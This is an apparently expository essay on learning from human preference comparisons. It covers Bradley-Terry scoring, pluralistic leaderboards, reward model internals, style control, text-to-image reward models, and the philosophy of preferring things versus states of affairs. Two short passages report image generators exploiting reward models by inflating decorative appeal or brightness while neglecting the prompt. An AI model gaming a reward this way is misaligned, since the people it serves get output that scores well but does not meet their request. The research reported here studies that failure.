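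In the worked example, such a model could reproduce every win rate by giving B a fixed value and dividing A and C between high and low values. The cautious rule would then choose B. But a model could also fit the same win rates by giving A a fixed value and spreading out B and C, and the rule would then choose A. The three win rates alone can't distinguish between these models, though data on many related answers may help.

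A bell curve has only one peak, so it represents two camps of voters poorly. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) model the scores without fixing the shape of the curve in advance. Their network starts from random noise and refines it in steps until it becomes a score. Repeating this many times produces a sample of possible scores. Answers that drew more disagreement in repeated human annotations tended to have samples with more distinct peaks.

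Pairwise data contain no scores to train such a network on, so Wang and colleagues create them, always scoring the chosen answer one point above the rejected one. If an answer wins half of its comparisons, the network is trained towards two different scores for it, whether the judges were two groups with opposing preferences or were guessing. The shape of the learned distribution is therefore weak evidence about what people value.

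### Scores for each group

If a developer knew which group each patient belonged to, the chatbot could give A to the larger group and C to the smaller one. The average value would be 1.0, which is higher than if everyone got B.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that one comparison per person can be enough to do this when the groups are known. Their method allows people to belong to several groups at once. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. In the worst-served group, the best fixed choice would have been worth 8% more on average than what members got (a distortion of 1.08), compared with 28% more under a method that ignored groups (1.28). But if group membership reveals nothing about what people want, their method can't improve on the general limit.

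Separate scores also require extra training and memory, because each type of user needs its own reward model (*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2025). The paper describes a way to train a language model for the best average result without reward models, but this method needs fuller information about the annotators. With more than three types of user, any such method has to discard the comparisons on which the types disagree.

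There is some evidence that Arena's voters differ by language. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Separate Bradley-Terry rankings for each language or language family had much more widely spread scores and predicted the votes better than the global ranking did. Splitting the votes at random, by hour or by task alone had a much smaller effect.

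Moondra and colleagues' other figures are less convincing. Nearly two thirds of the decisive votes are canceled by an opposite vote on the same two models. This happens when pairs split two to one on average, and voters who share one ranking but sometimes waver could produce such splits. They also report that five rankings cover over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for one. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it well enough, so adding rankings can't lower the figure, and every decisive vote would agree with either a ranking or its exact reverse. Since the data don't identify voters, they can't check whether a person stays in the same group from one vote to the next.

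### Conditions from voting theory

Condorcet consistency, one of the best-known conditions voting theorists use to judge voting rules, requires a rule to rank an item first if a majority prefers it to each other item. Bradley-Terry can violate this condition even when pooling produces no cycles. With the insincere votes and each pair compared equally often, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but Bradley-Terry ranks B first.

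Chatbots trained on such scores nevertheless work well. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, attribute this partly to how developers collect comparisons. Usually only one annotator judges each pair of answers, so the recorded win rate is either 0% or 100%. If annotators compare all the pairs and one answer beats all the others, it has the most wins and gets the highest score. Xiao and colleagues call this benefit "largely incidental", because developers use one annotator per pair to save money.

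But the guarantee applies to the recorded choices, which may not match what most people prefer. If one randomly picked annotator compares A with B and another compares A with C, A wins both comparisons only 36% of the time, even though most people prefer A to B and most prefer A to C. The result therefore explains at most part of why people like the chatbots.

When several annotators judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose keeping only the majority's choice. Bradley-Terry then ranks answers by how many others they beat. This is the Copeland rule, which satisfies Condorcet consistency. In the worked example, it still chooses A, whose average value is 0.6.

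Another rule, maximal lotteries, picks an item at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other item would beat the pick more than half the time on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. In the worked example it chooses A, since A beats everything else. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues, 2026) finds that the rule can itself be very sensitive to differences in people's preferences.

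A leaderboard can serve different voters without choosing one winner for all of them, as long as each voter likes some model near the top. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this as local stability, which requires that no more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to all of the top k.

They illustrate the condition with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. In another, users have ten different rankings, but every pair of models has the same win rate as in the first. Bradley-Terry therefore gives both populations the same top three, a, b and c. In the second population, every user's favorite is one of these three. In the first, 40% of users prefer f to all three, which is more than the one third that local stability allows.

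Haghtalab and colleagues tested whether this could happen on Arena by simulating users whose rankings of 20 leading models clustered around the real Arena rankings for 20 kinds of prompt. When users stayed close to the ranking for their kind of prompt, the top four and top five under Bradley-Terry were unstable. With more variation, only the top five was unstable. With the most variation, every top group was stable because no large group of users wanted the same model from outside it. Each simulated user is interested in one kind of prompt, so the results show that instability is possible on Arena but not how common it is.

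Their own ranking methods were stable in every simulation. But these methods need several comparisons from each user, roughly in proportion to the number of top places that should be stable, and must choose each pair based on that user's earlier answers. They therefore can't be applied to the votes Arena has already collected.

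## How a reward model represents the answers it scores

A reward model computes each score from the answer's text, so it can score answers that nobody has voted on. How it represents the text therefore determines which other answers' scores rise or fall when the model is trained on an annotator's choice.

### From text to a number

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. The language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. Its layers successively adjust each token's vector based on the tokens before it. The reward model uses the last token's final vector to compute a single number, the answer's score, whereas a chatbot uses that vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

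For the patient's question, the input is the question followed by one of the answers. The last token comes after all the others, so its vector, h, can carry information about the whole exchange. The reward model also learns a vector w of the same length and a constant b. The score is

r = w · h + b,

which means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in w, adding up the results, and adding b. The vector w is a direction, and an answer scores higher the further its own vector lies along it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined two public reward models in which h has 4,096 numbers. Two answers can differ in nearly all of them and still get the same score.

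An annotator's choice enters through the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where σ is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point, and 1.31 when it trails by one. Training adjusts w and the layers beneath it to lower the average loss, which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

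Suppose h had only two numbers, one for how much formatting an answer has and one for how firmly it tells the reader to see a doctor. (Real vectors don't come with such labels.) Answer A is (1, 0), answer B is (0, 1), and w starts at (0, 0), so both score zero. An annotator chooses B. A training step of size one, applied only to w, adds half of B − A to it, because the model had given A a 50% chance of being chosen. Now w is (−0.5, 0.5), so A scores −0.5 and B scores 0.5.

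The same step changes the score of every other answer. A heavily formatted answer about sleeping pills, with the vector (2, 0), now scores −1, though no annotator has compared it with another answer. The annotator may have chosen B only for its advice, but the model has also learned to give heavily formatted answers lower scores.

It is hard to tell from the network why an answer got its score. Each layer adds something to h, so the score is exactly a sum of contributions from the layers, but the largest contributions don't necessarily have the largest effect on it. Nadaf swapped parts of the computation between a preferred and a rejected answer and measured how much the score changed. The correlation between a part's contribution and its effect on the score was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. Other parts of the network may compensate when one changes.

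### Answers that meet only once

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) notes that reward models are trained on far fewer comparisons per item than are used to rank chess players or chatbots. At the time of the study, the chatbot leaderboard Arena had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, or more than 26,000 for each. In reward modelling, annotators typically compare each answer only once, so N answers come with about N/2 comparisons.

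Estimating a separate score for each of N answers from random comparisons requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 100,000 answers that is over a million, but the annotators would have supplied 50,000. Separate scores would also be useless for new answers.

Sports analysts face a similar problem with a new team, and they predict its strength from known features such as its players or funding. In 1973 the statistician Springall published a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each score is a weighted sum of known features. A reward model also computes each score as a weighted sum, but its features are the numbers in h, which the network learns to compute.

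Answers with similar vectors must then get similar scores. A pharmacist's plan for stopping the medicine might have the same headings as answer A but take two months instead of two weeks. If the network gives the two plans nearly the same vector, votes against the dangerous two-week plan will also lower the score of the safe two-month plan.

Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable network can learn the true differences in value between answers from enough comparisons, if value varies smoothly with the vectors. They also assume that the vectors contain whatever determines an answer's value. The proof depends heavily on this assumption, because it rules out cases like the two plans.

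Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so only the shared network connects the scores of answers to different prompts. Developers could also ask for comparisons across prompts. Sun and colleagues randomly paired answers to different prompts and trained reward models on the comparisons. These models did better than models trained on same-prompt comparisons, especially when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality. But the annotator in these experiments was another reward model, which already scored answers to all prompts on one scale. People may have no such scale, and it isn't clear what a person would mean by calling advice about a medicine better than a poem.

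### When the right order is enough

For some purposes, the size of the gap between two scores doesn't matter. If a chatbot writes three answers worth 3, 2 and 1, a reward model that scores them 100, 5 and 4 still picks the best one. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks any two answers in the order of their true values. They assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when the true difference is larger. If annotators are also nearly always right on most pairs, a model that nearly always agrees with them will nearly always rank pairs correctly.

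The Bradley-Terry loss is only one way to get a useful score. In a simpler method, Sun and colleagues labelled every chosen answer "won" and every rejected answer "lost", then trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label from one answer at a time. They used the predicted log-odds of winning as the score.

They compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 training runs, using six language models and two datasets. Each reward model picked the answer it scored highest out of 500, and the artificial annotator judged that answer. The classifiers usually did better, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, a lower error rate than most developers can expect from human annotators.

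In reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the result depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. Under that penalty, the optimal chatbot gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1, a prompt has only two possible answers, which start out equally likely, and two reward models rank them in the same order. If the first model scores them one point apart, the trained chatbot gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. If the second scores them four points apart, the chatbot trained on it gives that answer 98% of the time.

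### The score inside a language model

Solving that formula for r gives the implicit score of direct preference optimization. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) writes it, without the constant that depends on the prompt, as

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability under the starting model. During training, this score replaces w · h + b in the loss above.

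The implicit score measures how much training has changed an answer's probability, not how probable the answer is. Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 40 in a billion and answer B a probability of 1 in a billion, and training halves A's probability and doubles B's. With β at 0.1, A's implicit score is −0.07 and B's is 0.07, so B ranks higher even though the trained model is still ten times as likely to write A.

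A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the implicit score is a sum with one term for each token. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) shows that this sum makes the implicit score much more flexible than an explicit score, which depends on one vector at the end. When the training labels were randomized, the implicit score fitted them almost perfectly and got worse at predicting real choices, while the explicit model's loss stayed close to that of guessing. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that an implicit score reflects what annotators prefer.

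*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also describes a newer kind of explicit reward model. The developer asks a language model whether the answer is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score, so there is no vector w.

### Scoring a picture with its caption

Image reward models take a caption and an image together and return one score, and they are usually trained with the same loss. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), two older models used different kinds of data: PickScore was trained on about 500,000 choices that members of the public made on a website, and ImageReward on about 137,000 comparisons by experts, who rated how well each image matched its caption, how well made it was, and whether it was harmless.

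Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested text-to-image reward models in two ways. One test gave a model two images for the same caption and checked whether it gave a higher score to the image people preferred. The other kept the image fixed and checked whether the model scored a correct caption above a wrong one, such as one with the wrong number of objects. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on both tests.

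| Model | Preferred image | Correct caption |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, a general image-text model | 57.1% | 68.2% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 66.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model HPSv3 was built from | 56.6% | 89.4% |

An accuracy of 66.8% is slightly higher than a single person's accuracy on the ImageReward test, which *Test-Time Reasoning Through Visual Human Preferences with VLMs and Soft Rewards* (Gambashidze, Sobolev and colleagues, 2025) lists as 65.1%. People disagree about images too often for a perfect score to be possible.

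The caption column is more worrying. Training on preferences made HPSv3 better at predicting which image people liked, but worse than its starting model at telling whether an image matched its caption. Su and colleagues explain this by splitting the score into two parts, one that depends on the image alone and one that depends on the match:

r(image, caption) = a(image) + m(image, caption).

When two images share a caption, they can differ in both a, how attractive the image is, and m, how well it matches the caption. The glowing picture of the fisherman who is only holding his net may win because of a, even though the flat grey one has the higher m. If prettier images usually win, the model can lower its loss by learning a and neglecting m. When one image is paired with two captions, a is the same for both and cancels out, so the model can lower its loss only by learning m.

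Su and colleagues therefore added about 37,000 pairs with a shared image to about 120,000 ordinary pairs. Their reward model predicted people's choices about as well as HPSv2 and HPSv3, and matched captions to images much better than any of the preference-trained models. Image generators that used its scores also followed complicated prompts more closely. The added pairs came from existing collections of right and wrong descriptions, not from people's preferences, so the developers in effect chose to give accuracy more weight than the model had learned to give it from people's votes.

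More votes don't remove the problem. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that Arena trained on about 5 million image votes. When an image generator was trained to maximize this model's score alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. The images became more decorated and sometimes left out things the prompt had asked for. An AI judge preferred even the best version of the trained generator to the original only 50.7% of the time.

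Ban and colleagues then combined the preference score with checklists of what each prompt required, and the judge's figure rose to 64.2%. With further safeguards, the generator gained 69 points on Arena, enough to win about 60% of votes against the original. That gain came from real voters, so the checklists seem to have measured something people want that the preference score largely did not.

A score that rewards the look of an image is also easy for a generator to exploit. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) warns that generators can raise their scores by adjusting brightness, contrast and saturation while ignoring the caption. Ban and colleagues randomly varied these properties in their training images to make the score depend on them less.

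### One choice and many differences

A choice between two texts also doesn't show which feature decided it. If answer A is longer than answer B, has a heading and numbered steps, takes a definite position, and gives dangerous advice, a rater who chooses B may have disliked any of these features. More comparisons help only if the features vary independently, and in ordinary chatbot answers many of them tend to occur together.

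Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding which differences between two answers are associated with being chosen, described in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. They first turn each answer into a vector and subtract one vector from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on pairs in which that feature is strong. A second language model checks the description on new pairs, and the researchers drop descriptions that don't fit. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when length is held constant.

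The method was applied to seven datasets, excluding questions with objectively correct answers: Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit, PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu 3. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features predicted people's choices at 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for a full reward model. A handful of describable differences therefore accounts for most of what a reward model can predict.

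Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. In 60.4% of cases, the explanation matched at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is decent support for the method, although people's explanations are an unreliable guide to their actual reasons.

### What a dataset can measure

Annotators can't express a preference about something that never varies between the answers they compare. If both answers to every medical question recommended seeing a doctor, we couldn't tell from the choices whether people want that advice. Movva and colleagues call the differences that occur between paired answers a dataset's "measurable preferences", and they call the differences that predict which answer annotators choose its "expressed preferences".

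The same person could reveal quite different things about themselves in PRISM and Community Alignment, because the people who built the two datasets chose the answers differently. Both projects asked participants for conversations guided by their values. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and on subjects such as abortion the paired answers often differed in whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with deliberately different values, and these differed more in substance, such as whether they recommended practical steps or a change of attitude.

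The same feature can have opposite effects in different datasets. Reddit users tend to favour informal answers and jokes, while annotators in PRISM and HH-RLHF tend to reject them. On Arena, refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 percentage points.

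Reddit users and PRISM's participants answered different questions in different settings, so these results don't show that the two groups have opposite tastes. The same person can enjoy a joke about sandwiches and dislike one about abortion. A reward model trained on a mixture of the datasets could learn how preferences vary with the setting if the prompts made the setting clear. If the prompts don't make it clear, the setting is hidden context, and the model has to average the preferences from the two settings.

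In Community Alignment, an answer that emphasized sustainability was 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that people were rejecting these answers as off-topic, because the questions had nothing to do with sustainability. A reward model could instead learn to score answers lower for emphasizing sustainability, even when the question is about it.

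Something similar could happen with the patient's question. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowers an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. That is often reasonable, because evasive answers don't help. But answer B begins with "it depends on the medicine", and a reward model that has learned to penalize hedging may score B below A even though B is correct.

Once developers know what is in the data, they can change it. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 Arena choices in which voters had preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. Training on the edited data raised the reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and left its other results about the same. The reversed labels reflect what the developers think voters should have preferred.

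### What the trained models pick up

A reward model may not learn every pattern in its training data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 copies of a reward model on different parts of PRISM and another 25 on different parts of Community Alignment. In each set, 20 copies trained on any given pair of answers and the other five did not. If only the 20 predict well which answer was chosen, they have memorized the choice, but if the other five predict it equally well, they have applied something they learned from other pairs.

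In PRISM, the best predictor of how well the reward models did was which language model had written each answer. The reward models did not receive this information, but they could infer it from the writing. They did badly on unseen pairs in which the annotator had rejected an answer from a usually popular language model, and had to memorize such pairs during training. Similarly, they gave higher scores by default to longer answers and to answers that did as the user asked, and memorized the exceptions.

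It is reasonable to guess an answer's quality from which language model wrote it, because models that people usually prefer do tend to write better answers. But in reinforcement learning, all the answers to be scored come from one language model, so recognizing the author doesn't help. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models performed worse when the same language model had written both answers.

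The reward models also used much of their capacity on easy cases, where people rated one answer much higher than the other. They fitted these pairs especially well in the training data, but did little better than usual on such pairs outside it. In PRISM this is partly because the training objective included the size of the rating difference. The pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the reward models were not directly given this difference.

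The individual estimates are noisy because there are only five models for each unseen pair. The features explain roughly 40% to 50% of the variation in how well models predict unseen choices. Verhoeven and colleagues also stress that their results are associations. A model that scores long answers highly might be responding to something else that long answers contain.

### Every possible one-word answer

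In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided choosing features by testing every possible single-token answer to a question. They had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies, which ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

The models agreed less than one might expect, given that they were built for the same job. Two came from the same developer but were built from different language models. The first ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top, while the second ranked "freedom" and "opportunity" there. The lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violent crimes in the first model, and to fragments of code in the second. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups.

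Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear more often in rejected answers, because annotators reject hateful texts and hateful texts mention the groups they attack. The training step in the two-number example would then give these words low scores, since it marks down everything that sets the rejected answer apart. But the researchers did not trace the low scores to the training data, so their explanation remains a plausible guess.

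Some of a reward model's preferences may not come from annotators. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even among words with similar emotional value. This held in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the worst thing ever, but in only two when it asked for the best. One would expect a language model trained to predict text to prefer common words, and this preference seems to persist through the later training on comparisons.

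Single tokens are very unlike the answers these models learned from, so an odd ranking here doesn't mean that a model ranks normal answers badly. But it does show that annotators' choices leave much of a model's scoring undetermined. This matters more in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot trained to get high scores can end up writing texts unlike any that annotators compared.

### Adjusting for style

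Leaderboards try to separate style from substance with a method called style control. It adds the differences in presentation to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds of A over B = s_A − s_B + γ(f_A − f_B).

Here f is a feature such as the amount of bold text, and γ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The equation can include several such terms. The adjusted score s measures the advantage a chatbot still has when the two answers have the same style. Arena has used an adjusted ranking as its default since May 2025.

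Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied the method to 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, a public voting site that the French government runs. After they adjusted for other formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 11% when they also adjusted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, which is equivalent to winning 52.6% of votes instead of 50%. A more varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds.

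These effects are small for a single vote, but they can change rankings because chatbots have consistent habits and many have similar scores. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 chatbots by at least ten places. For example, gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared their chatbot rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. The correlation with the broadest benchmark fell from 0.717 before any adjustment to 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. The ranking adjusted for formatting was slightly further from all seven benchmarks than the original was, though the differences were within the margin of error. If style were only a distraction, adjusting for it should have brought the ranking closer to what the chatbots can do.

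So there is no sign that the adjustment gives a better measure of capability. It may remove some information about capability, since developers who are good at training a chatbot to solve problems are probably also good at training it to present the solutions. But the benchmarks mostly test science, mathematics and programming, so they can't show whether an adjusted ranking is a better guide to clear writing or sound advice.

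The size of the adjustment also varies with the votes, so a leaderboard cannot measure a fixed human taste for length or lists once and subtract it. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same starting model, then asked people to compare the results. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. The estimated effect of extra list items was several times larger than the estimate Arena published in 2024, and the effect of length more than doubled between the study's two rounds of voting.

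One chatbot in that study shows why length is hard to classify. Between the two rounds, each agent could study the votes on its own chatbot and train it further. For the chatbot with the largest gain, the typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Even after the adjustment for length and formatting, its rating rose from 207 points below a reference chatbot to 35 below. Voters may have liked getting complete answers, in which case the extra length was an improvement.

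### Whether style is a bias

Calling a preference for bold text a bias implies that the choices fail to meet some standard. Bold text is a distraction if people were asked which answer is more accurate, but if they were asked which they prefer, choosing the bold one because they like it is correct. "Which is better?" could mean either, so the votes alone can't show whether the preference is a bias.

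Annotators' tastes also differ. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, although lists win overall. Using one γ for everybody would be the wrong adjustment for those annotators under either reading of the question, because they don't share the taste it describes.

In the French data, bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 7% higher odds when they voted after several. Formatting may matter less once people have engaged with the content, or the users who choose to continue a conversation may have different questions or habits.

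An experiment could at least show how style affects people's choices. Researchers could prepare answers A and B with and without formatting and ask people to compare all four versions. If plain B beats plain A, but formatted A beats plain B, the formatting changed the result. Zilinskas and colleagues call for experiments of this kind, with the content held fixed. Until then, they recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which seems right, since readers might reasonably want either one.

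Even that experiment wouldn't show whether the people who chose formatted A had made a mistake. To find out, the researchers could tell them that two weeks is too fast for some medicines and ask again. If some switch to B, they wanted safe advice all along, and the layout misled them about which answer gave it. But someone who chose a poem for its layout could learn everything about it and still like it best, in which case the choice wasn't a mistake.

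Formatting might also help the patient. A bold heading would help a worried person find the warning in answer B, but it makes the dangerous plan in answer A look official. Style control subtracts the same amount for the heading in both cases.

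## Whether people prefer things or states of affairs

An annotator who switches from answer A to answer B after learning that A is dangerous wanted the patient to be safe, while a reader who likes a poem may want nothing beyond the poem. In *Is preference primitive?*, the philosopher Mulligan distinguishes object-preferences from propositional preferences. An object-preference is a preference for one thing over another, such as one poem over another. A propositional preference is a preference that one thing be the case rather than another, such as that the patient ask a pharmacist rather than stop the medicine alone. A state of affairs is a way things are or could be, and a proposition describes it.

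The economists' habit of speaking of preferences between goods runs into trouble sooner than the view of most philosophers, that all preferences are propositional.

### Goods and their uses

An economist might describe a shopper's options as bundles of goods, each written as a list of quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such lists omit what the shopper wants the goods for. Whether she prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

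In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, the economist Lancaster (1976) set out his proposal from ten years earlier that people's preferences are for the characteristics of goods, which each good has in fixed proportions. A preference between two goods then follows from the characteristics each one has.

Polisson (2011), in *Goods versus Characteristics*, tested this idea on British households' purchases of milk, using three goods (whole, semi-skimmed and skimmed milk) and two characteristics ("milkiness" and fat). Suppose for simplicity that semi-skimmed milk has half the fat of whole milk and skimmed milk has none. A shopper who cares only about the two characteristics will regard a litre of semi-skimmed as equal to half a litre of whole milk plus half a litre of skimmed, and will buy whichever is cheaper. Unless the two options cost exactly the same, she will never buy all three kinds at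 once. A shopper with preferences between the milks themselves might buy any combination.

Preferences for characteristics always imply preferences for goods, so any purchases that fit Lancaster's account also fit the ordinary one. Polisson therefore weighed how often each account fitted the purchases against how many patterns of purchases it excluded. Lancaster's account did better on average. But its whole advantage came from describing milk with two numbers instead of three, and some other two-number description might have done just as well, so the result is weak evidence that shoppers care about fat and milkiness rather than about milk itself.

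Characteristics alone don't solve the problem of the wood and bricks either. Wood can burn whether or not its owner wants a fire, so a list of its properties doesn't show why she wants it. Economists have tried adding a "household production function", a rule for what a household can make from the goods it buys. These functions are very hard to determine, and according to the encyclopedia, many people think it simpler to describe people as preferring some states of the world to others. The shopper then prefers being warm to having a shelter, or the reverse.

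### Apples, pears and Sweden

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright reached a similar view in *The logic of preference reconsidered* (1972). His example is someone who prefers apples to pears, perhaps because he likes the taste of apples better. This person prefers one taste to another. A taste is a quality, and to prefer one quality to another is roughly to prefer a state in which something has the first quality to a state in which something has the second. Von Wright thus turns the preference for apples into a preference between states of affairs.

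Von Wright treats countries the same way. To prefer country A to country B is to prefer visiting A, living there, trading with it, or something similar. Since we explain preferences between things through preferences between states, he takes preferences between states to be more basic. But in the passage Mulligan quotes, he declines to claim that this is "always and necessarily so".

Mulligan thinks people often prefer things rather than states of affairs. He starts from ordinary language, particularly a poem by Wisława Szymborska that lists her preferences, including cats, Dickens over Dostoyevsky, and Grimms' fairy tales over the front pages of newspapers. Most of the items are things. But grammar is weak evidence for his view. "I want a beer" mentions only a beer, but everyone understands that the speaker wants to drink it.

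Mulligan's better argument is that preferring one thing to another can explain preferring one state of affairs to another. If we ask someone why she would rather live in Sweden than in France, she can answer, "Because I prefer Sweden." If preferring Sweden were the same as preferring to live there, her answer would only repeat what we already knew. Similarly, someone may want a society to realize freedom rather than equality because he prefers freedom to equality. Mulligan accepts that a preference for Sweden may have grown out of things the person did in both countries, but he replies that it can still later be her reason for wanting to live there.

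By "I prefer Sweden", she could also mean that she isn't moving just for a job, and that her wish to live there belongs to a larger pattern of preferences. Perhaps she would also rather spend her holidays in Sweden, read Swedish novels and see the Swedish team win. This pattern is not identical to any one preference in it, so it can help to explain each of them. Mulligan's argument therefore works against someone who equates the preference for Sweden with the preference for living there, but not against someone who equates it with the whole pattern. To decide between Mulligan and this second opponent, we would need a case in which a person has the object-preference and none of the propositional ones.

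### Which state of affairs?

Anyone who wants to replace things with states of affairs has to say which states. Sinhababu (2015), in *Advantages of Propositionalism*, shows why this matters with two people who desire Johnny Depp. Jenny wants to make love to him, and Charles, a cannibal, wants to eat him. If the object of each desire were simply Depp, they would desire the same thing, which seems absurd, and we would have no idea what either was about to do. Sinhababu concludes that "Jenny desires Depp" is shorthand for saying that she desires that something be the case, and that listeners fill in the rest from what they know about her.

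He extends this to liking. If Tim likes to taste chocolate and Lou likes to look at its smooth brown surface, they don't like the same thing.

Sinhababu says he has no formula for expanding the shorthand. He says only that, in general, desiring a thing is desiring some state of affairs that involves it. That covers too much, because someone who wants to pour every bottle of gin down the drain desires a state of affairs that involves gin, but doesn't desire gin. *Limits of Propositionalism*, a reply to Sinhababu, argues that any attempt to treat such sentences as shorthand will count people as desiring things they don't desire. It also notes that naming a more definite state leaves many details open, so Charles might not be satisfied, for instance, if Depp came covered in wasabi.

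Von Wright deals with the details by holding other things equal. In his strictest sense, a person prefers one state to another only if she prefers it in every pair of possible worlds that differ in those two states and nothing else. (A possible world is a complete way things could be.) Someone who nearly always wants an apple, but wants a pear when there is blue cheese, has no preference in this sense between eating an apple and eating a pear, although people would ordinarily say that she prefers apples. Von Wright accepts that such preferences don't arrange all states in a single order.

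Reducing preferences between things to preferences between states of affairs usually yields too many candidate states of affairs, with no rule for choosing one. This doesn't refute the reduction, because a defender can say that "she prefers apples" is vague about which of her many preferences it refers to, such as those about eating, buying and smelling apples, and that she has no further preference for apples apart from these.

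### Liking a thing

*Limits of Propositionalism* concedes that desire may well always be propositional, since desires are supposed to determine what would satisfy a person. It argues against propositionalism about liking, loving, hating and fearing. For example, someone might stay away from a party because she hates gin and believes there will be nothing else to drink. Her hatred helps explain what she does, and it appears to be directed at gin, not at a proposition about gin.

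Sinhababu could ask what she hates about it. Presumably she hates the taste, since she wouldn't mind standing next to a bottle. The paper answers that people can have attitudes of both kinds, so defenders of its view can use every propositional explanation that Sinhababu can, and some others as well. It adds that Jenny and Charles like the same thing in one sense but not in another. This is a fair reply, but it leaves open whether the additional attitudes explain anything further once we know everything that the person wants to be the case.

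If people can simply like things, their preferences between things can be explained by how much they like each one. Mulligan discusses the view that a preference is just a relation between two attitudes. A person who likes one picture very much and another slightly thereby prefers the first. Her preference need not involve a proposition, or even the thought that the first picture is better. On the rival view, which Mulligan traces to the philosopher Franz Brentano, preferring is a distinct experience, an impression that one thing is better than the other.

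The first view works well for simple pleasures but less well when the attitudes differ in kind. If someone admires one picture enormously and adores another a little, it isn't obvious that she prefers either. An annotator who has to choose between them may construct a preference only while answering, by forming an impression of which is better.

By Sinhababu's standard for desires, an annotator who clicks on a picture after two seconds, without formulating a proposition, can still have a propositional preference, as long as some states of affairs would satisfy it and others wouldn't. The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that most mammals can't represent themselves, so a hungry dog desires food and not that it should have food. Sinhababu replies that a desire doesn't need to contain a sentence. Whatever makes the dog try to eat the meat, and not try to mate with it, is enough to make its desire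 a desire to eat.

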